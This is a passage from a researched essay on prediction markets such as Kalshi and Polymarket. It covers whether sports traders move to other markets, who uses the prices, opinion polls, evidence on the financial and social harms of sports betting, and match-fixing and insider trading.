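The only public evidence that Kalshi's sports customers go on to trade other subjects is company statements. a16z crypto's *Chart of the week* (2026) reports that Kalshi's founders see entertainment, crypto, politics and culture growing faster than sport and retaining traders better. It describes sport as a "wedge product", meaning one that brings in new customers. The venture capital firm behind a16z crypto is an investor in Kalshi, and the post gives no figures for how many customers move on to other subjects.

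Rude Vulture's *Betting on Politics Much Bigger Than Betting On Sports* quotes Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, making a similar argument about "volume cohorts", or groups of customers tracked over time. He thinks sport will inevitably be a much smaller share of trading within a year or two. But better retention in politics doesn't show that the traders came from sport, since people who joined for the presidential election and stayed would produce the same result. If political traders are the more loyal customers, Kalshi might do better to recruit them directly.

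Pew Research Center notes that Kalshi doesn't publish records that would let outsiders follow its customers. Polymarket's records are public. Typical users stuck mostly to one subject during the six weeks that Pew studied, but data from those weeks can't show which subject first brought them to the site.

The biggest traders don't seem to trade on a wide range of events. According to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, only three of the 100 Polymarket accounts that traded the most money were also among the 100 that traded on the most events. This evidence is indirect, since an account could trade on a few events in several subjects, but it doesn't suggest that big traders who come for one event go on to trade on hundreds of neglected ones.

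The midterms also gave Polymarket's large and growing number of sports bettors an easy chance to try election markets, but they evidently kept most of their money out of them. TickFoundry found that Polymarket's total volume rose by 23% in the month before the vote, mostly because of sport. US elections accounted for 3.4% of that month's trading, compared with 77% in the final month of the 2024 campaign. The drop is unsurprising, since a midterm is much less exciting than a presidential race.

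### Separating sport from the general boom

A handful of exchanges is too small a sample to settle the question, especially since the law explains much of what happened to them. Iowa and PredictIt had strict limits, TradeSports and Intrade had trouble with US authorities, and Betfair operated under British law. Kalshi's growth also coincided with friendlier regulators, heavy advertising and wide press coverage of prediction markets after the 2024 election. Any of these could have brought in people to trade on politics or economics.

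Polymarket grew rapidly without relying mainly on sport. Its volume rose from $73 million in 2023 to $9 billion in 2024, according to Sacra, and 65% of its trading in October and November 2024 was on politics. According to The Cryptonomist, it had $16.8 billion of non-sports trading in the first quarter of 2026, while Kalshi, which depended far more on sport, had $5.5 billion.

Kalshi moved ahead in non-sports trading in early May, with $1.7 billion in two weeks against Polymarket's $689 million, but its lead may come entirely from parlays. In the 30 days to 12 May, Kalshi's parlay trading was twice as large as its genuine non-sports trading. If The Cryptonomist's $1.7 billion figure includes parlays in the same proportion, only about $570 million of it was genuine non-sports trading.

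Election markets may also have helped sports markets by giving them a legal opening and many of their first customers. Luana Lopes Lara, Kalshi's co-founder, told Axios that the industry's biggest change was the company's 2024 court victory in a case about election contracts. Kalshi launched sports contracts less than four months later, when the public had just watched prediction markets call the presidential race.

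Kalshi could answer much of the question by releasing records it already has. Researchers would need the date each customer joined, the first subject they traded and everything they traded afterwards, all without names. They could then see what share of sports customers later traded on economics, politics or science, and how much those customers added to each market. Kalshi has already given Crane and Strumpf similar records for its 2024 election markets.

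Even those records wouldn't prove that sport caused the later trades, because some customers would have joined anyway. A court order that blocked sports contracts in one state but left other contracts available would provide a better test. If sports contracts draw people into the other markets, residents of that state should gradually trade less on inflation and elections than people in similar states. Kalshi could also show economic contracts to a random half of its new sports customers and compare what the two halves trade over the next year.

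Researchers could start now with Polymarket's public data. The dataset used in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* records the time, account and subject of each trade, so they could follow the accounts whose first trade was on a game. They should also measure whether these customers narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices in serious markets, or made the forecasts more accurate.

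## Who uses the prices, and for what

A market's forecast can benefit society even if all the traders are gambling, as long as someone else uses it to make a better decision. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, says about 70% of its users come to look at the odds rather than to trade, according to Webull. The figure doesn't show which odds they look at, and some may be deciding whether to bet. The best-documented readers are newsrooms, economists and investors, who mostly use prices on politics and the economy.

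### News organisations

Newsrooms publish prediction market prices, including prices on trivial events. CNN and Kalshi announced a partnership in December 2025 that covers politics, news, culture and weather and puts a live ticker of Kalshi's odds on screen, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025). In *How Kalshi infects the news*, Legum counted at least 115 CNN segments on the odds by early July 2026. CNBC, which also made a deal with Kalshi in December 2025, had by then published 58 articles that did little more than report a Kalshi price, including one about whether Michael Jackson would top Spotify's chart.

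News and financial services also display the prices. The Wall Street Journal's parent company shows Polymarket's odds in the newspaper's articles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). InGame reports that Google Finance has agreements with both Polymarket and Kalshi, and that Bloomberg's terminals carry Kalshi's prices.

This coverage is weak evidence that editors find the prices valuable, because the exchanges seem to pay for much of it. Mansour told Axios that CNN doesn't pay for Kalshi's data, and Legum cites reports that Kalshi pays CNN. CNBC discloses that its relationship with Kalshi includes a minority investment and "customer acquisition", which Legum takes to mean a payment for each viewer who becomes a customer. A newspaper that commissions a poll spends its own money, which is a better sign that it wants the information.

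Fox's agreement with Kalshi is also a paid sponsorship. According to DeFi Rate's *Fox to Integrate Kalshi Forecasts Across Platforms, Excluding Politics*, Fox will show the odds on subjects such as the economy and the weather but not in its election coverage, where it relies on its own polling team.

The exchanges have a legal reason to want this publicity. CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) argues that they need a visible supply of contracts on politics, economics and culture to defend their status as federally regulated financial markets. On this view, coverage of the serious markets helps protect the sports business. Sport may also subsidize that coverage, such as the recession odds now shown on television, since it brings in most of Kalshi's fees and so presumably pays for much of the publicity.

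It is much harder to find a viewer who did anything differently because of the odds. A CNN spokesman described them as a complement to polls and other reporting, a modest and probably fair claim.

### Economists and the Federal Reserve

Academic economists use the prices as data. Diercks and colleagues list several examples in a Federal Reserve working paper, which found Kalshi's economic forecasts about as good as professional ones. Swanson, Wang and Wu used Kalshi's prices to study how the Fed's announcements change expectations of growth and inflation. Another group used Polymarket's prices to study the Fed's independence. Researchers also use sports prices, but mainly to study betting and forecasting.

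Diercks and colleagues suggest that policymakers could use the prices to check whether people have understood their statements. In the summer of 2025, for example, the price of a July interest-rate cut rose to 25% after two Fed governors spoke, then fell after a strong employment report. If officials gave a speech to prepare people for a cut and the price didn't move, they would know to be clearer next time. The researchers also found that the Fed's press conferences tend to reduce the probability traders assign to unusually high interest rates, an effect that a single average forecast would not show.

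No interest-rate decision is known to have changed because of these prices. The paper speaks only for its three authors, one of whom works at the Fed. The Economist's *How Kalshi can help the Federal Reserve* (2026) noted in May that the incoming chair, Kevin Warsh, liked real-time data but didn't appear to have publicly endorsed prediction markets. In June the Fed's adoption of them was still only a possibility, according to Marquez (2026), in *Will Warsh utilise prediction markets as research tool in Fed data overhaul?*

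The Economist also points out that a $500 trade can still move some of Kalshi's economic prices. Some of these prices seem to follow GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's running estimate of economic growth, so the Fed would partly be looking at its own estimate if it used them. Economic contracts, the ones of most interest to a central bank, make up just 1–2% of trading on the two exchanges.

### Investors and political campaigns

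Hedge funds pay for prediction market data, which is better evidence that it is useful than a sponsored ticker. Polymarket sells them live feeds, according to Burch's *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?* (2026). Kalshi has widened access to its records through the data company BMLL. The announcement, *BMLL, Kalshi Expand Access to Prediction Market Data* (Traders Magazine, 2026), describes growing interest from quantitative researchers and funds that trade on economic trends.

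Investors may already have acted on prediction-market odds about an election. Donald Trump's odds rose in the summer of 2024, and the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, says this may have helped start the "Trump trade", in which investors bought dollars, US shares and cryptocurrency. They were also reading polls and news, so it is unclear how much the odds influenced them. The public benefit is also uncertain, because one fund's gain from early news may be someone else's loss, as with Hirshleifer's corn traders.

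Sean Clegg, an adviser to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that prediction markets increasingly influence Democratic strategists, donors and primary voters. This is one adviser's impression, and he doesn't identify a donation that changed because of them. But donors plausibly prefer candidates who seem to have a chance, and accurate odds could help them avoid wasting money.

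Bad odds could make them abandon a candidate who would have won. In August 2026 David Crowley won Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, although Francesca Hong had been the overwhelming favourite on both exchanges (Grigera Naón, *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, 2026). Polls had also put Crowley far behind. A strategist who worked for him told NPR that the markets merely react late to polls and news (Michigan Public, *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, 2026). One upset doesn't prove the strategist right, but it does show that a market can fail to correct the polls when a correction would be most useful.

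### Who reads the sports prices

Sports prices have fewer documented uses outside betting. CNN's deal doesn't list sport among its subjects. Before Fox's deal was final, reports said it would leave out Fox Sports, although much of the trading is on sport. Sports Illustrated has a data agreement with a smaller company, Galactic. Sports broadcasters can also get odds from bookmakers, and ESPN has had a partnership with the sportsbook DraftKings.

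In letters to the CFTC, the leagues describe these markets as a danger to their games. Burch quotes the National Basketball Association (NBA) as saying they pose a greater risk to the integrity of sport than legal sportsbooks do. The National Football League asked exchanges to avoid events that someone could easily manipulate or know in advance, such as a broadcaster's choice of words. A league could look for match-fixing by checking for unusual price movements, but this use would exist only because people bet on the game.

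Bookmakers and similar companies use the exchanges to reduce their risk. InGame reports that PrizePicks, which runs fantasy sports contests, has done so by asking traders on Kalshi to quote it a price. Kalshi has also set up a hedging programme for sportsbooks, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Files Sportsbook Hedging Program, Partners with Game Point Capital*. Hedging may let a bookmaker accept larger bets or offer better odds, but it only moves gambling risk from one company to another.

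### Hedging with sports contracts

Game Point Capital, an insurer in South Carolina, has a more convincing use for sports contracts, which is to hedge its own risk. It insures teams and universities against the bonuses they owe when they win, and has traditionally passed on some of that risk through markets such as Lloyd's of London. In February 2026 it made its first hedges on Kalshi, for two NBA teams, according to The Block's *Kalshi inks sports hedging deal with Game Point* (2026).

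Mahasenan (2026) reports in *Kalshi, Game Point Hedge Sports Bonuses* that one of these hedges cost 6% of the payout, compared with 12–13% from a traditional reinsurer. At those rates, covering a $1 million bonus would cost $60,000 on Kalshi and at least $120,000 from the reinsurer. The sports market seems to have improved a real decision here. However, the reinsurer's rate may be a typical quote rather than an offer for exactly the same risk, and the team benefits only if the insurer passes on the saving.

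The known hedges on sport, apart from those of bookmakers and fantasy sports companies, are:

| Who had the risk | What they were hedging | Known sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two NBA teams | Bonuses for success | Not public |
| Osasuna, a Spanish football club | Relegation | $7 million of cover |
| Louisiana State University (LSU) | Its football coach's bonuses | $3 million of trades |
| The Jeffrey, a Manhattan bar | Free drinks if the Knicks won | $5,000 stake |
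| Forme, a retail brand | A sports promotion | Not public |

The LSU risk, like Osasuna's, reached Kalshi through another company, according to InGame's *LSU Football Coach Kiffin’s Bonuses Hedged Using $3 Million Kalshi Trades*. LSU didn't respond to questions, and Game Point would neither confirm nor deny that it was involved.

The two promotions show Kalshi seeking out hedgers. Hoffman reports that the company suggested the Knicks promotion to the bar, and a marketing specialist quoted by Modern Retail says companies like Kalshi seek out retail brands. According to Fortune (2026), the bar appeared in early June to be the only small business that had ever hedged on Kalshi.

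The known sums for these hedges total about $10 million. Burch puts Kalshi's sports trading in May 2026 at $10.4 billion, so the hedges equal about 0.1% of that month's volume. The comparison is rough because some of the sums may be stakes and others payouts.

Many hedges must be private. Mansour says Game Point issues hundreds of millions of dollars of sports insurance a year. If it moved $500 million of that to Kalshi, the hedges would amount to about 0.4% of a year's sports trading at May's rate. Hedging could therefore become quite useful to teams while accounting for almost none of the trading.

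Galaxy Digital, a cryptocurrency company, said it had put $10 million into a Kalshi contract while Congress was considering a bill on cryptocurrency regulation. That hedge was about as large as all the known sports hedges combined. A new law could affect much of such a company's business, and bookmakers offer no obvious alternative for hedging that risk.

### What the public thinks these markets are

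In May 2026 the Harris Poll surveyed 2,045 US adults online for the National Council on Problem Gambling. When asked what prediction markets were most like, 45% said gambling, 27% investing, 10% a way to make extra money, 7% entertainment and 2% something else, while 10% weren't sure (*National Survey Finds Broad Public Support for Consumer Protections*, 2026).

The wording of the National Council on Problem Gambling's survey probably helped the industry. The full results show that before answering, people read that these markets use the "wisdom of the crowds" to set prices that represent an event's probability. But none of the answer choices described the markets as a source of forecasts, so the survey doesn't measure how many people see them that way.

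The survey also found that 21% of adults had used a prediction market. That would be more than 50 million Americans, whereas Burch reports about 5 million active users on Kalshi and 2.3 million on Polymarket worldwide. Some people trade through other apps, such as Robinhood, but the gap is so large that the survey probably sampled too many traders or some respondents misunderstood the question.

Other polls have asked different questions, paraphrased here:

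| Who paid for or ran the poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, a survey firm | 1,000 people, March 2026 | Which of nine activities are gambling? | 63% included prediction markets |
| Gambling Is Not Investing, a campaign group | 15,029 adults, March 2026 | Is betting on sport through prediction markets the same as gambling? | 81% yes |
| American Gaming Association, the casino industry's trade group | 2,025 registered voters, August 2025 | Are sports event contracts gambling or a financial instrument? | 85% gambling |
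| Kalshi | Americans, September 2025 | Should people be able to "invest" in outcomes such as elections or crop yields? | 70% yes |

The campaign group's poll asked specifically about sport (James 2026, *Morning Consult Poll*; The Center Square, *Most Americans say prediction markets resemble gambling, poll finds*), as did the casino group's (Front Office Sports). Kalshi's poll didn't mention sport, as Burch points out. The sponsors therefore got the answers that suited them, but the answers don't contradict one another, because someone can reasonably regard a contract on a game as gambling and one on the harvest as an investment.

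In Verasight's *Most Americans count buying a lottery ticket as gambling* (2026), 63% of respondents counted prediction markets as gambling, which is high given that only 72% counted buying a lottery ticket and 25% counted trading shares. An Ipsos poll described in *Are Prediction Markets Gambling?* found that most people saw no benefit to society from prediction markets, though most Americans didn't yet know about them.

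The closest evidence on why traders use these markets comes from a National Council on Problem Gambling survey. Among men aged 18 to 34, about half of whom said they had used such a market, 37% likened the markets to gambling, 30% to investing, 19% to entertainment and 11% to a way of making extra money. But how people describe the markets doesn't show why traders use them. A better survey would ask traders what they hoped to gain from each of their last few trades and whether they had anything to hedge, and would separate sport from other subjects.

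### What economists think

The Clark Center asked its panel of finance experts whether prediction markets forecast the economy and financial markets substantially more accurately than traditional methods, such as surveys of professionals. With answers weighted by each expert's confidence, 36% agreed, 26% disagreed and 37% were uncertain.

The experts were more united on regulation, with 57% agreeing that ordinary traders would be better off if the rules were more like those for gambling than those for financial derivatives. The forecasting question was about economic and financial outcomes, so the panel's answers are not evidence that sports prices are useful.

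### How published prices can mislead

Television presenters often call a market price a "chance". In *The Media Needs to Dig Deeper Into the Value Claims*, Vincent considers this misleading because richer bettors' beliefs have more influence on the price. He also warns against showing prices beside polls as though they were interchangeable, since a candidate whose contract costs 60 cents is in a close race, while one with the support of 60% of voters is heading for a landslide.

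Viewers also can't see how little money may have been traded to set a price. In January 2026 CNN reported a 43% chance on Kalshi that Trump would acquire part of Greenland. One presenter said this meant "a lot of people made bets", and the other called it a very high chance. Legum found that the price had earlier risen from 30% to 39% in about two days on only $24,000 of Yes trades. Kalshi's political prices tend to be too close to 50%, so the real chance was probably lower than 43%.

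People can misread even an accurate price if they don't know why it moved. During the slow vote count in Los Angeles' mayoral primary in June 2026, the odds changed as new results arrived, as they should. Some influencers presented the changes as evidence of fraud, and Kalshi and Polymarket had sponsored some of their posts, according to Allyn and Joffe-Block (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud*. In August, senators demanded action from both companies in a letter published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2026).

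In August an unknown firm called Median Strategies published invented polls on three elections, including the same mayoral race. That poll showed the mayor, Karen Bass, about 12 points ahead of her opponent, and her campaign shared it. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) found that Bass's price on Kalshi rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes of the firm's post. On Polymarket, about 20 accounts bought thousands of contracts on her within minutes. The fake polls for Wisconsin and Nevada had no visible effect on prices.

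The evidence so far doesn't support many people's suspicion that the polls were an attempt to profit from the markets. The 21-year-old behind them called them a social experiment. Kalshi found no trades by him on the races involved, and a Polymarket employee said he didn't seem to have an account there, according to Michigan Public. The employee's statement is less reassuring because Polymarket's international exchange lets people trade anonymously.

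Kalshi's spokesman said the episode showed that election markets filter out misinformation, because traders who act on it lose money. He has a point, since the fake poll moved the price by only about 2 percentage points, while anyone who believed the poll would have been badly wrong about the race. But the small movement doesn't prove that traders recognized the poll as fake. Trading was thin, with a typical trade under $10 in the week before, so few people may have been paying attention. A single genuine poll might not have moved the price much either.

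Journalists and poll analysts discovered that the poll was false, which no one could have learned from the market price. The New York Times and the polling site FiftyPlusOne left the firm's polls out of their averages because it hadn't provided basic information about them. The firm admitted the fraud to the Los Angeles Times.

Deliberate manipulation would be a harder test. Kalshi says that when a trader put more than $1 million on one candidate in the Los Angeles primary, the odds moved for only nine seconds. That quick recovery is impressive if the company's account is right, but it depends on other traders having enough money ready to push the price back. The Greenland market, where $24,000 of buying accompanied a 9-point rise, apparently had far fewer such traders.

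## Social costs: what studies of sports betting show

Kalshi has offered sports contracts only since January 2025, so researchers have had little time to study how these affect people's finances or health. Legal sportsbooks have spread across most of the United States since 2018, and economists have measured how savings, debt, violence and suicide changed as sportsbooks arrived. Those studies are the best available guide to the social costs of betting on exchanges, though the products and rules differ.

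### Comparing states

In May 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept most sports betting inside Nevada. States then legalised it at different times, and some still haven't. Researchers can therefore compare changes in a state that legalised betting with changes over the same months in states that hadn't yet, a method called difference-in-differences.

Suppose the share of borrowers who are behind on their payments rises from 10% to 12% in a state that legalises betting, and from 11% to 12% in one that doesn't. The estimated effect of legalisation is the difference between the two rises, 1 percentage point. The states can start at different levels, but researchers have to assume that both rates would have risen by the same amount without legalisation. They can check whether the rates moved together beforehand, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards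 if betting had stayed illegal. The assumption may well be wrong here, because many states legalised betting during or soon after the pandemic, which disrupted some states more than others.

The method also assumes that legalisation in one state doesn't affect its neighbours. This isn't quite true, because people drive across the border to bet. In *Sports Betting Across Borders*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper, Goss and Mangrum (2026) found that legalisation raised sportsbook spending roughly tenfold. Spending in counties within 15 miles of a legal state rose by about 14% as much, and the effect disappeared by 60 miles. Studies that don't account for these border counties will slightly underestimate the effect of legalisation.

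### Savings and debt

Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, followed the bank and card transactions of 230,171 households through 26 legalisations of online betting. Deposits with sportsbooks rose by about $25 a quarter per household, or about $179 for each household that bet. Net payments into investment accounts fell by $53 a quarter, or 14%, with a margin of error of about $24. This suggests that people bet partly with money they would otherwise have invested, not only with money they would have spent on other entertainment.

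The researchers then used the fact that men bet more than women. Within each state, they compared households that shopped heavily at stores with mostly male customers to other households. By this method, they estimated that each extra dollar of betting reduced investment by 99 cents, with a margin of error that runs from about 6 cents to $1.92.

Households that had saved little over the previous year did worst. Their credit-card debt rose by $368, about 8% of the average balance, relative to that of better savers, and they overdrew their bank accounts more often.

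The direction of these results is more believable than their size, because some of the figures are too large for betting alone to explain. Among the low savers, betting deposits rose by only about $16 a quarter, while net investment fell by about $158 and spending on restaurants, cable, entertainment and travel rose by about $295. Better savers spent about $121 more a quarter on the same things, nearly four times the rise in their betting. Baker and colleagues think people spend more on these things because they go well with watching and betting on sport. They checked that investment had moved in parallel across states before legalisation and that local economic growth didn't predict which states would legalise. But the states may have differed in other ways afterwards, such as how quickly normal life resumed after the pandemic.

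Studies of credit records find that betting does some damage, but their estimates of how much differ. *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) uses the records of about 7 million people. The version accepted by *Management Science* reports that legal betting of any kind lowered the average credit score by 0.7 points, and that adding online betting lowered it by about 12.

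A 12-point fall in the average credit score seems too large for the number of people who bet. In Baker and colleagues' data, about 14% of households in legal states bet. If they account for the whole fall, their scores must have dropped by an average of 86 points. A loan default could lower someone's score that much, but a third of the bettors deposited only about $26 each in total.

Estimates of the effect on bankruptcy also vary. Hollenbeck (2025), in *Sports Gambling research overview*, reports a 27% rise after online betting arrived, or about 2 more bankruptcies per 10,000 people on a base of about 7. Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests* quotes a version of this estimate with a rise of about 25%, or one more per 10,000, which would mean roughly 30,000 extra bankruptcies a year nationally. Michigan Public's *When legal sports betting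 surges, so do Americans' financial problems* (2026) reports a 10% rise.

Goss and Mangrum used different credit records and allowed for cross-border betting. They counted a payment as late once it was at least 90 days overdue. These are some of their results, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Level before | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late on any debt, all ages | 10.7% | +0.31 | ±0.22 |
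| Late on a credit card, under 40 | 12.9% | +1.02 | ±0.55 |
| Late on a car loan, under 40 | 9.8% | +0.55 | ±0.61 |
| Late on a credit card, over 65 | 4.8% | −0.21 | ±0.41 |
| Bankruptcy on credit report | 3.0% | −0.25 | ±0.35 |
| Foreclosure on credit report | 0.35% | −0.02 | ±0.04 |

Younger people fell behind on their credit cards more often, while people over 65, who bet much less, did not. This is what we would expect if betting were the cause. The lack of a rise in bankruptcy conflicts with the findings of Hollenbeck and colleagues, but the two measures differ. A bankruptcy stays on a credit report for years, so a recent rise in new cases would barely change the share of people who have one.

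The effect on bettors must be larger than these averages. Legalisation led an extra 3.1% of people to deposit money with a sportsbook in a given quarter. If these people account for the whole 0.31-point rise in late payments, their rate of late payment rose by 10 percentage points. This estimate is probably too high, because more people bet at some point in a year than in any one quarter. If legalisation drew in 10% of people over a year, the figure would be about 3 points.

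In counties just across the border from a legal state, betting rose much less than in the legal state itself, but young people's late credit-card payments rose slightly more, by 1.25 points. Goss and Mangrum suggest the reason may be that legal states spend some of their betting taxes on helplines and support groups, which their neighbours lack. Something other than betting could also have been hurting young borrowers in both places.

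Some newer work looks at basic needs. *Wagering the Bread Money* finds that legalisation reduced food sufficiency, a survey measure of whether households have enough to eat, by 2.1% among working-age adults without a college degree. The effect lasted three to five months and returned in later football seasons. *Legal Sports Betting Linked To Food Insecurity, Study Finds* adds that the share of renters up to date on rent fell by 2.4 percentage points. The timing is consistent with football betting, but heating bills and holiday spending follow a similar seasonal pattern.

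### Violence, suicide and drinking

Economists already knew that men attack their partners more often after the local football team loses a game it was expected to win. Arnesen and Matsuzawa (2025), in *Sports Betting Legalization Amplifies Emotional Cues & Intimate Partner Violence*, tested whether legal betting makes this worse. They used reports from 2,447 police agencies between 2011 and 2022, and counted cases in which a man assaulted or threatened his partner at home on a Sunday afternoon or evening during the NFL season. They defined an upset loss as a defeat in a game that bookmakers had favoured the team to win by at least four points, which happens to the average team about once a season.

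This design is stronger than a plain comparison of states, where a weak local economy might cause both violence and gambling. A weak economy won't make a favourite lose a particular game, because results are close to random once researchers allow for the bookmakers' expectations.

After an upset loss, reports were about 9% higher than normal where betting was legal and about 3% higher where it wasn't. The paper's estimates of the extra effect of legal betting range from 4 to 10 percentage points, which seems to depend partly on whether they include a slight general fall in reports after legalisation. The 9% increase amounts to one extra report for every 2.5 to 3 million people on such a Sunday, though many assaults are never reported to the police.

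Several details point to lost bets as the cause. Reports did not rise on the morning before the game. The effect appeared in states with mobile betting but not where people could bet only in person. It was large on Sundays just after payday and small on other Sundays. An alternative statistical method gave a larger but less certain estimate, with a p-value of 0.07.

Rice University's *Legal sports betting linked to sharp increases in violent crime, study finds* describes a much larger effect, with crime in states that legalised betting rising by 30–70% between the start of a game and four hours after its end. A rise that large is hard to believe when only a few per cent of people took up betting in a given quarter. The data also end in 2021, so the pandemic covers much of the period after legalisation.

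The evidence on suicide is mixed. *Sports Betting Legalisation and Suicide Mortality* (2026) finds no detectable change overall, but the annual rate rose by about 2 per 100,000 among men aged 15 to 34 and fell by about 2.4 per 100,000 among men aged 35 to 54. Few people would have expected sports betting to reduce suicide among middle-aged men, so either change could reflect chance or some other difference between states. *Let it Ride!*, an earlier study of suicides and helpline calls, gives some support to the rise among young men. The effect it found on suicide was also strongest among young, unmarried men, according to George Mason University's *Is legalized sports betting a safe bet?* (2026).

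Mental health improved among men aged 18 to 24 after legalisation, worsened among married men aged 30 to 34, and didn't change for women, according to Hamilton College's description of research by Stephen Wu and colleagues. The result for the youngest men is the opposite of the harm described above, but the findings don't strictly conflict, because betting could entertain most young men while making a few desperate. Dividing people into many groups also makes it easier to find a striking result by chance.

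*Gambling and Substance Use* (2026) compared drinking and smoking across states. The study found no meaningful effect among adults as a whole, according to The Brighter Side of News' *The hidden cost of the mobile sports betting and binge drinking*. Psychiatric News, however, says online betting laws may have made binge drinking more frequent.

### From sportsbooks to exchanges

Much of the harm in these studies comes from online betting. Online access had a far larger effect on credit scores than legal betting in general, and the rise in suicide among young men was largest in states that allowed only online betting. Exchanges reach their customers mainly through phones, so in this respect they resemble online sportsbooks, the more harmful kind.

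Exchanges are usually somewhat cheaper, especially for parlays, but that doesn't protect people who respond by betting more.

Prediction markets and sports betting apps allow similarly fast betting. Daily Citizen's *Kalshi, Prediction Markets Make It Easy for Kids to Gamble Online* argues that both offer constant action and remove natural pauses, such as a walk to a cash machine, when a gambler might reconsider. The article comes from a campaigning organisation, but its argument is consistent with the research on phones. Exchanges also let customers sell during a game, which can help cautious traders limit their losses but gives impulsive traders more chances to trade.

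Exchanges and sportsbooks differ more clearly in their minimum age, which is 18 on exchanges and usually 21 at sportsbooks. The credit studies found the clearest damage among people under 40, though they don't isolate those under 21. In New York City, 18-to-20-year-olds lost more per Kalshi account than older customers did.

Exchanges can also advertise where sportsbooks can't operate. *2026 Membership Book*, which opponents of the exchanges produced, quotes an advertisement in which Kalshi called itself "The First Nationwide Legal Sports Betting Platform." According to Texas Scorecard, a legal brief includes Instagram advertisements in which Kalshi promoted itself as a legal way to bet on college basketball in California and Texas. The Center Square reports that Fanatics, a sportsbook company, has also launched a prediction app in 24 states without legal sports betting.

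Many states let people ban themselves from every licensed sportsbook at once, and require sportsbooks to offer deposit or loss limits. AIBM's *Prediction Markets Landscape Scan* (2026) notes that event contracts fall outside state gaming law, so an exchange doesn't have to check a state's exclusion list. Kalshi offers its own voluntary deposit caps and self-exclusion, but these don't stop a customer from opening an account with a competitor. This gap matters most to people who already know they have a problem, and a shared exclusion list for all exchanges and brokers would largely close it.

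Exchanges have probably done much less total harm than sportsbooks so far, because customers have lost less on them. US sportsbooks took in $13.7 billion of revenue in 2024, according to George Mason University. Customers who accepted offers on Kalshi lost an estimated $583.5 million between 2021 and May 2026, which is about 4% of the sportsbooks' revenue in 2024 alone. But Kalshi has grown quickly since then, and it isn't the only exchange.

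### Evidence from the exchanges themselves

There is little direct evidence of addiction. Arnesen and Matsuzawa cite a figure showing that calls to the National Problem Gambling Helpline rose by 45% between 2021 and 2022, but that was before exchanges offered sport. Calls are also an imperfect measure because they depend on how many people know the helpline's number. Helplines and clinics could provide better evidence by recording which products each person uses and which they used first.

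Connecticut's comptroller, Sean Scanlon, published a report on prediction markets in the summer of 2026. According to *As prediction markets grow, CT comptroller warns of 'dark side'* (Lockhart, 2026), the report found that the platforms had led to gambling addiction and insider trading, and that companies had marketed them to people under 21. An official report can document advertisements and individual cases, but to show that the platforms cause addiction, it would need to compare their customers with similar people who lacked access, because some customers would have gambled elsewhere.

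The social costs of exchanges are best studied in the states where they were the first legal way to bet on sport from home. The research firm Eilers & Krejcik Gaming estimated that 69% of trading in sports contracts came from the 19 states without legal online sportsbooks (Edelstein 2026, *EKG Report*). California and Texas alone accounted for 43%. For many people in those states, exchanges may have had much the same effect as legalisation.

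No published study seems to have measured debt, violence or suicide in these states since exchanges arrived. Kalshi opened its sports markets across the country at once, so researchers can't compare early states with late ones. They could instead test whether late payments rose faster after January 2025 in states without sportsbooks, where exchanges made a bigger difference, than in states that already had them.

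It may also be too early to see much of the exchanges' effect. In Goss and Mangrum's data, late payments began to rise about a year after legalisation and were still rising after three years. The bankruptcies that Michigan Public describes tended to appear after about two years. If exchanges have similar effects, much of the damage from the 2025 football season wouldn't show up until 2027.

Exchanges also make future studies of sportsbooks harder. States without legal sportsbooks have served as the comparison group, but their residents can now bet on Kalshi. If that betting raises debt there, comparisons between states will understate the harm from sportsbooks. Goss and Mangrum's spending data already run to the third quarter of 2025, and their list of betting companies doesn't include Kalshi.

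### Fixed games and inside information

Betting can also harm the sport by giving players a reason to play badly. In January 2026 federal prosecutors announced several indictments in a betting investigation involving college basketball (Lichtenberg, 2026, *America's new love affair with gambling drives Kalshi to $871 million haul*). That month Charlie Baker, the president of the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs most US college sport, asked state regulators to end bets on individual players' performances and other high-risk bets, such as those on a low first-half score. A player can easily keep his own score below 10 points, and people might not notice because his team may still win.

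The indictments concerned sports betting in general, so they show the temptation to fix games but not that exchanges add to it. Exchanges do give a fixer another place to bet, and they don't restrict winners. A fixer also needs other people's money to win, so the liquidity that helps an insurer hedge a bonus also makes a fixed game more profitable. But Kalshi told Fortune that it checks every trader's identity and uses its own and outside surveillance systems. Those checks should make a suspicious bet easier to trace than one with an illegal bookmaker.

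Many trivial events are easier to rig than a game. Coinbase's chief executive, for example, settled the betting contracts about his investor call in a few seconds, without needing help from teammates or risking the loss of a game.

Some economists argue that insiders should be welcome in markets because they know more than anyone else. Suppose a "Yes" contract on a basketball star scoring at least 20 points costs 60 cents, and a team physiotherapist knows that he has hurt his knee and has only a 20% chance of doing so. She buys "No" contracts at 40 cents that are worth 80, and her buying pushes the "Yes" price down towards 20 cents. The forecast becomes more accurate, and anyone who buys "Yes" afterwards gets a fairer price.

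But ordinary customers pay for the physiotherapist's profit, because market makers who fear informed traders offer everyone worse prices. Customers may also stop trading if they think the market is full of insiders. In return, the public learns about the knee perhaps an hour before the team announces it, which helps almost nobody except bettors.

The argument is stronger for consequential events. If a bank's employees know it is about to fail, their trades could warn depositors in time to act. Even then, the chance to profit might lead an employee to keep quiet until he has finished buying, or to care less about saving the bank.

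Match-fixing shows most clearly why accuracy is the wrong test. A player who has agreed to miss his shots can make the market's forecast more accurate by betting on the result, but the forecast improves only because he has made the game worse.

### Enjoyment, switching and small losses

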